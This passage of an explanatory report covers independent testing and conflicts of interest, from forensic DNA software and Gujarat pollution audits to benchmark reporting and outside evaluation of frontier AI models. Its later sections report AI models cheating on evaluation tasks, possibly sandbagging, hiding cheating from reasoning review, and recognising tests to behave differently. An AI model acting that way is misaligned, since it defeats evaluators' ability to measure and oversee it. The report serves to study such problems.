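The same article by STRmix's developers also undermines Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years by describing a much quicker approach. When a test gives an odd result, an expert looks for the cause in the relevant part of the code. This requires access to both the code and the working program. Cybergenetics' terms in Pickett prevented this approach because they let the expert look at the code but not run it.

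Code review has found errors in simpler forensic software. In 2008 New Jersey's supreme court ordered a breathalyser manufacturer to disclose its code, and outside reviewers found significant mistakes. Breathalysers are also easier to test, because their readings can be checked against blood samples.

### Independent verification and validation

Software engineers have a more thorough procedure called verification and validation, which starts with written requirements for what the program must do, including when the data are incomplete or strange. Verification checks whether the program meets those requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. For the riskiest software, IEEE 1012, the standard that critics wanted for ShotSpotter, also calls for independent testers. Programmers often overlook their own mistakes, and colleagues with similar training may overlook the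 same ones.

If New York's laboratory had followed this procedure, its requirements would have listed the 15 locations and any reason to leave one out. A reviewer comparing the requirements with the code would have found either a function missing from the requirements or a rule that a geneticist could question. The record of changes would have shown when staff added the function, and the plan for testing new versions would have required them to repeat the earlier tests. Pickett's lawyers asked for these kinds of records because code alone does not always show what a program's authors intended.

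Forensic scientists use "validation" more narrowly, for tests on known samples. The main American guidelines for DNA-matching software require such tests but not code review. Adams told a Nebraska court that TrueAllele had only the "illusion of validation" because nobody had validated it as software. Nebraska's supreme court ruled in 2019 that software validation was unnecessary because the studies on DNA samples provided enough evidence that the program was reliable.

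### State v. Caneiro

In *State v. Caneiro*, the New Jersey defence team gained access to the source code and then argued that access was not enough. Prosecutors had charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of a family in 2018, and two laboratories had analysed DNA evidence with different versions of STRmix. STRmix's policy is to let defence experts see the code under a confidentiality agreement. In this case, the parties spent about three months negotiating a protective order. The experts inspected the first version over three days in November 2022 and the second in May 2024.

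The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender argued that STRmix was "safety-critical" software, meaning that its failure could cause severe harm, and that such software is reliable only after independent verification and validation. The office said that neither tests on known DNA samples nor a limited inspection by a defendant's experts could replace this process.

Judge Marc Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, rejected the argument on 6 March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument. New Jersey had by then replaced its general-acceptance test with a broader test of reliability. He found STRmix reliable in general, as used in both laboratories, and on the samples in this case, and left challenges to individual samples for cross-examination. He wrote that the defence's computer scientists had read the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further",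 and criticised them for calling a comprehensive review essential without completing one.

This criticism is partly fair. According to the prosecution, the defence experts had found no errors beyond those STRmix had already disclosed. The State of New Jersey also complained in a brief that most of them had "never even bothered to try STRmix". If so, most of them had not run the software, which is how all 14 of the errors disclosed by 2021 were found.

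But the prosecution overstated the evidence when it said that the reviews demonstrated that STRmix works. According to the developers, three earlier inspections had missed errors, so another inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is sound. A defence team also can't reproduce years of development records and testing in a few days. Independent verification is a more realistic task for a developer, or for a laboratory deciding what to buy.

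Matthews and colleagues propose that laboratories use their purchasing power to make independent testing easier. Laboratories could require or favour products whose vendors disclose their bug records, test plans and test results, and refuse contracts that forbid outsiders to test the software or publish the results. They could also demand programs that run large batches of samples automatically, a feature that would have made FST easier to test. The review in *State v. Caneiro* served one defendant, but an independent review could then serve every defendant whose case involved the version reviewed.

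## What happens when the tested company chooses and pays the tester

Vendors often choose and pay the testers who review their systems, as ShotSpotter did when it hired Edgeworth. It is hard to tell whether this arrangement has biased a particular test, because nobody knows what the same tester would have reported if someone else had chosen and paid them. A field experiment in India measured the effect of such an arrangement on pollution audits.

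### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. A private firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm.

As safeguards, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

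Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them into a reformed scheme and left the rest in the old one. The reformed scheme made four changes:

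- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

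Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old scheme, where they measured the same pollutants at the same places and with the same methods as the auditors. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but honest auditors' readings should be too high about as often as they are too low. The table shows approximate shares of readings, calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants.

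| | Old scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old scheme, the readings for airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 73 percent of them just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), while the engineers measured 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Some false reporting continued under the reformed scheme, where auditors reported 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit and the engineers measured 14 percent there.

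Some audit firms worked in both schemes at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed scheme than at plants in the other. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, including at plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain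 than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme affect the average. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have done little alone. An auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund still has a reason to please a plant that can replace it next year. Without repeat checks, auditors could take higher pay and keep inventing readings.

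The bonuses started a year after the other changes, so their effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise them, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

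### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Gujarat's auditors appear to have made up many of their numbers, but in medicine, company funding is associated with favourable results even in studies that look well run. The main evidence is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the review combined 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials.

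In a 2017 review, Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier edition of the review, which also found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms, but the 2017 edition had too little evidence to settle whether this was true.

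Ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. These measures cover how researchers carried out a study, but a company can influence the result earlier by choosing the question. For example, it might compare its new drug with a weak dose of an older one, and even a flawlessly run trial would then favour the new drug.

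Company-funded trials could also produce more favourable results without any bias, if companies pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to trials, so the medical studies are weaker evidence about cause than the Gujarat experiment.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in newer data. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent), compared with 85 of 106 that also had other funders (80 percent). All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison can't show what happens without it, and highly cited trials may be more successful than most. Trials whose full protocol was available favoured the sponsor about as often as the others. A published protocol lets readers see the choices a sponsor made, but those choices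 can still affect the results.

### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys. In October 2021, NCS4, a centre for sports venue security at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanners at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. In the public report, published in March 2022, the scanners scored 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the result validation from a "trusted, fully independent third party".

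Evolv had paid for the test. The research publication IPVM obtained public records showing Evolv's role and shared them with the BBC. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft contract that names Evolv as the sponsor, and two sources put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two of the centre's lunches, at a listed price of $10,000 each, and the public report mentioned neither the payment for the test nor the lunch sponsorships.

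The emails show that Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. The criteria covered 41 areas, and some had little to do with finding weapons. The scanner earned full marks in one of these because its tablets showed a red icon when they lost their connection. If all 41 areas counted equally and knives were one of them, a score of zero for knives would have lowered the total only to about 2.81.

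The public report on Evolv's scanner combined eight tests of weapons detection into one average of 2.7. The score for large knives, 1.3 out of 3, appeared only in a private report. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the scanner missed large knives on 42 percent of 24 walks through it. IPVM gives a miss rate of 47 percent for all knives and says that the scanner never detected some types. These numbers are small, but they are enough to contradict Evolv's claim that the scanner could detect all weapons.

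The two versions came out of months of editing. IPVM obtained at least 14 drafts, in which Evolv executives used tracked changes to delete passages, including the finding that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers" about the knife results. A statement that objects such as umbrellas "will" cause false alerts was changed to "may". The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether the centre could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but the centre kept it. According to NBC Chicago, the public report had 25 pages and the private one had 52.

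Evolv replied that it had never asked for changes to the scores, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing chief's email. It also argued that publishing details would show attackers how to get past the scanners, and said customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. The security argument has some merit, and the BBC itself withheld the types of knives involved. But buyers could have learned that the scanner often missed knives without learning which types, and disclosing the payment would not have helped attackers.

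The university centre, NCS4, denied that Evolv had edited the report directly, and said tracked changes were a way to collect feedback. It also said its reports were records of observations and "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising. Its *Operational Exercise* web page now describes the tests as a service for vendors, who help set the criteria and review the draft.

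IPVM is not neutral, since Evolv had refused to let it test the scanners, but Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when the BBC asked. The evaluators seem to have done their job. Evolv said it had not picked them, and they scored the scanner poorly on knives and wanted customers to know. Evolv influenced the criteria and the published text, so choosing independent evaluators wasn't enough.

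In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. A second charge concerned the company's claim that the university test was fully independent (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The complaint also described a school where the scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing. After officials made the scanner more sensitive, it had what the agency called "a 50% false alarm rate", which could mean either that half of its alarms were false or that half of harmless visitors set it off.

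Evolv settled the day the agency filed the case. The agreed order bars it from misrepresenting tests or their results and lets some schools cancel their contracts. It does not require Evolv to have someone else retest the scanners.

### Who pays for tests of frontier models

Evaluators of frontier AI models have mostly had to set their own rules on funding. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, including from foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

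METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that this free access was a source of conflicting incentives. She also said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up no more than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of AI models, to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch relies mainly on donors, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000. The largest recent one was $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Government testing can avoid both developer funding and donations, as NIST's face recognition programme does.

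Donations can also create a bias, because people who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds such risks. Gujarat's bonuses were better designed in this respect, because they rewarded accurate readings, whether high or low.

METR is now less likely to need a developer's money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That could pay for a great deal of access to public models, but developers still decide whether an evaluator can test a model they haven't released. Donations give METR what the central fund gave auditors in Gujarat, a source of payment other than the company being tested, but that company can still choose its tester.

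This dependence may affect what evaluators publish even when companies don't pay them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. METR stood by its conclusions, and there may be good reasons not to rank companies based on a pilot project. But published comparisons can be useful, as NIST's were in the FTC's case against IntelliVision.

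METR has also published unfavourable findings. In 2026 its staff reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. These reports show that METR can criticise companies it depends on, but they don't show whether it would have written more without that dependence. Duflo and colleagues could measure the bias of Gujarat's auditors only because someone else repeated the readings.

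Repeat checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available. This would work well for tasks with a clear score, but less well for a judgement such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, because two careful evaluators could honestly disagree.

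Random assignment would be harder for frontier models than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do much the same work. Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and a new one needs time to learn a company's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Evaluators of frontier models also have more to lose from a false report than firms selling cheap pollution audits, since few buyers would want an evaluation from a discredited organisation. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough, and point out that a few well-known firms dominated American auditing and credit rating and still produced unreliable reports.

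Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were mainly those that an accurate report would have hurt most. But a developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily may face no penalty for a bad result. Publicity can sometimes replace a penalty, as it seems to have done for the companies named in Gender Shades, but only if the evaluator is free to publish.

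## How AI developers shape the scores they publish

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The company normally runs these tests itself, and its choice of benchmarks, settings, number of attempts and model version can raise a score even if it misreports nothing.

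### Benchmarks, attempts and computing time

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39 percent appeared in a single announcement. A customer comparing two models by their announcements will often find few benchmarks in common, though developers' longer technical documents, which the study left out, may contain more results.

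Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under the same conditions for only eight of the reports, while for 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. In 2024 OpenAI compared its GPT-4o with rivals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It let GPT-4o reason step by step but used rivals' scores obtained without this help. GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent, but 87.2 percent when tested the same way as its rivals, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption.

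Allowing a model extra attempts can raise its score a lot. If the tester gives credit for any success in ten independent attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will get credit for it about 65 percent of the time. Such a score is informative if the developer labels it clearly, but a customer can't use it to judge how often a single answer will be right.

For tasks such as repairing software, the score also depends on the scaffold (or harness), the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

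The gap was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, measured 99.9 percent on its ARC-AGI-3 test with a powerful harness and 63 percent with the standard one. Both figures are correct, and even the lower one was higher than any other public model's score. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.99 percent, with the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

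Several scores in that announcement changed within hours. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so these figures match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by this much. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, but a developer that runs a noisy test repeatedly and publishes the best result can gain several points without improving the model.

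### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied the ranking using data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

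*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that providers could privately test several variants of a model and publish only one score. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Private testing can raise a score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 variants have the same true score μ, and the limited number of votes adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each measured score. The chance that all 27 measured scores are below μ + *x*σ is Φ(*x*)^27, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This reaches one half at *x* = 1.95, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations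 too high. On average, it is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

Singh and colleagues measured some of this noise by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation of each score is about 11 points.

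| Equally good variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | Average gain in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A model that leads another by 22 points wins only about 53 percent of the votes between them, but that lead can move it up several places when scores are close.

LMArena disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same calculation gives a similar figure if the noise is about 5 points, as it could be with more votes. LMArena also objected that the two entries of the Cohere model had overlapping margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of noise.

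LMArena was right to criticise the researchers' simulation, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. The researchers did not have the final scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can calculate how much Meta gained.

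LMArena's best argument is that versions of a model differ in quality and testing helps a provider find the best one. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. But customers benefit only if the provider releases the version that earned the score. Dataconomy reported that Meta admitted to promoting Llama 4 with scores from a version other than the one available.

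Private testing also gives providers questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 percent. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on similar questions can raise a score much more than it raises general ability, but it doesn't show how far a model would rise in the Arena itself.

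The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter variants if there was capacity. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option, though those laboratories may have had fewer models to test.

The researchers wanted the Arena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. LMArena instead chose to mark a released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the provider tested more than ten variants in parallel. New votes reduce the bias because the provider didn't select the model based on them. But if the original score also came from 2,000 votes and the Arena still counts them, about half of the bias would remain when the Arena removes the label.

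### FrontierMath and the two versions of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, far more than earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems for Epoch AI didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions.

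Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, so outsiders had no finished held-out set to check the announced score against. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), Epoch published its own result of about 10 percent, which was lower than OpenAI's. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version for OpenAI, also found that the released version scored much lower on its older ARC-AGI-1 test.

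| Test of o3 | December 2024 preview | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | About 25% (OpenAI) | About 10% (Epoch AI) |
| ARC-AGI-1, lower computing setting | 76% (ARC Prize) | 41% (ARC Prize) |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher computing setting | 88% (ARC Prize) | 53% (ARC Prize) |

The settings for the preview and released versions of o3 weren't equivalent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, and that the computing power used for the preview wasn't available to customers. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not directly trained the released model on it. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and practical use. Epoch had also used an updated set of problems.

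ARC Prize tested both versions of the model itself and found that the later one scored much lower, which supports OpenAI's explanation. The FrontierMath gap is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or misreported its result. But customers in April 2025 could not buy the version that produced the December scores.

Held-out problems later allowed a more direct check. In 2026 Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath and compared its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on problems Epoch had held back. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, the model solved 52 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those OpenAI had never received. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

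These results show no clear benefit from access to the solutions, but they can't rule out a modest one. Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 problems in the main set, so a gap there would have to be about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance.

### Where independent scores agree

Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and none of its results differed significantly from the published scores. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and these averaged about one percentage point higher than Epoch's, which is within the margin of error. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8 percent and Epoch measured 67 percent. A developer may therefore report one benchmark accurately and present another misleadingly.

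A larger comparison from March 2026, described in *How We Built This*, found a similarly small gap, with developers' scores typically about 0.2 percentage points higher than independent ones. The project had enough data for only 15 benchmarks, and its own audit listed 27 problems with the method. It also discarded pairs of scores where the two sides had tested different models. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out cases like o3, where the difference between versions was the issue.

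In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 (52 percent) had scores that differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Among all combinations that more than one party had reported, only 7.2 percent differed by that much, so the rate depends heavily on which comparisons count. Neither figure measures whether the developers' scores were too high.

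These studies suggest that developers rarely misreport scores on simple question-and-answer tests, at least where someone has checked. Developers' scores are more likely to differ from independent ones when the scaffold, computing time or version of the model can vary, but they sometimes differ on simple tests too. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55 percent over 16 runs. Epoch thought different settings were responsible, but couldn't identify them because evaluators often don't publish their prompts.

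An independent score can also be wrong. Outside evaluators often reach a model through another company's servers, which may cut off answers or return errors that count as failures. Leaving out the failed tasks can inflate the score instead. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its highest setting, it got answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model was right on 82 percent of those, or about 30 percent of all 100 if the missing answers count as wrong. ARC Prize left this result off its ranking because the answered tasks seemed to be the easier ones.

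### Held-out questions, fixed settings and published logs

Epoch's current FrontierMath tests show how evaluators can limit some of these problems. Epoch keeps most of the questions private and gives every model the same instructions, tools and limit of a million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. It publishes complete logs for the public questions, so readers can see what the model did. It also keeps a public record of changes, including a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Scores from before and after that update aren't directly comparable, even for the same model.

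Fixed settings make comparisons fairer, but they can understate what a model can do with better tools. Publishing a standard result beside the best one, as ARC Prize's tests of Astra allow, shows readers both how models compare under the same settings and what a model can do with better tools. Developers could disclose much more about the settings they use. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both a developer and an outside party had reported scores. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries included 17 percent of them.

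Logs of individual answers can reveal faults that don't show in an average score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format for such logs and tests it by rerunning three models on 14 public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the official log for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. On another, the official run and the rerun used different questions.

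None of these measures stops a developer from testing many variants and publishing the best score. Limiting submissions, as NIST does for face recognition software, reduces how much a developer can gain this way. Publishing the number of variants tested would at least let readers estimate the gain.

Held-out questions also lose some of their protection once testing begins, because outside evaluators usually send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator has little way of checking. NIST avoids this risk in its face recognition tests by running the software on its own computers.

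## What outside evaluators of frontier AI models were allowed to see

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but testing one before release requires the developer's permission. The developer decides which version to share, for how long, and whether the evaluator sees anything besides the model's answers. In most documented cases up to early 2026, evaluators had between a few days and three weeks to test a model. During 2026, a few evaluators also gained access to developers' internal models and records, and by autumn some were working in the developers' offices.

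### The weeks before release

A pre-release evaluation usually begins when the developer shares a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The evaluator sends tasks to the developer's servers and studies the responses, which may involve looking for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful advice on biological weapons, or dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. The developer often summarises the results in the system card, a document it publishes with the model to describe the model's abilities and risks.

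The checkpoint that evaluators test may differ from the model that customers get. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Other evaluators have had only an early version, so their results may not apply to the released model. NIST's face recognition tests have the same problem because vendors send prototypes.

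METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is one of the best-documented cases. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The following spring, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had only eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, to assess two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for access or testing |
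|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
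| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures come from system cards and evaluators' reports quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. Many developers never disclosed how long outside evaluators had for testing, so the table may not be typical of the industry. Some of the disclosed figures conflict, including those for o3.

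Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

METR saw more of GPT-5 than a customer would because it could examine the model's reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of this text helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating on the tasks.

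Reasoning text is weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model in a way that hides problems. For example, a developer that penalised any mention of cheating might get a model that cheats without mentioning it. So METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading. METR had to take OpenAI's word for these answers, much as Edgeworth relied on ShotSpotter's rulings about customer complaints.

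METR's agreements with companies at the time required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. The published GPT-5 report left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the preliminary results. METR's Lucas Sato said none of these redactions affected the conclusions. These terms were still an improvement on those of METR's first work with GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, which it did under non-disclosure agreements. METR has said that nobody should call the 2023 work an audit, because METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

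### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, also test models before release. Their access to Anthropic's models has been brief. The British institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It had another one-week window for Claude Opus 4.6.

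Much of what is public about these arrangements comes from the developers. The system-card passages that miclchen quotes include dates and durations but omit whether the government testers could publish their own findings or ask for more time. An outsider therefore can't tell whether three working days on Opus 4.6 was enough for the testing the British institute wanted to do.

NIST has much more control over its face recognition tests than outside testers have over evaluations of frontier AI models, because it runs the software itself. An AI developer keeps its model on its own servers and decides when a tester's access begins. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer published an article titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

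Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They don't need to win work from the developers, and they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. But these advantages are of limited use if the developer gives the testers only a few days to work.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, a problem that giving evaluators more time would not solve. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that this evaluation awareness increasingly undermines black-box tests. During evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark produced reasoning about whether they were being tested.

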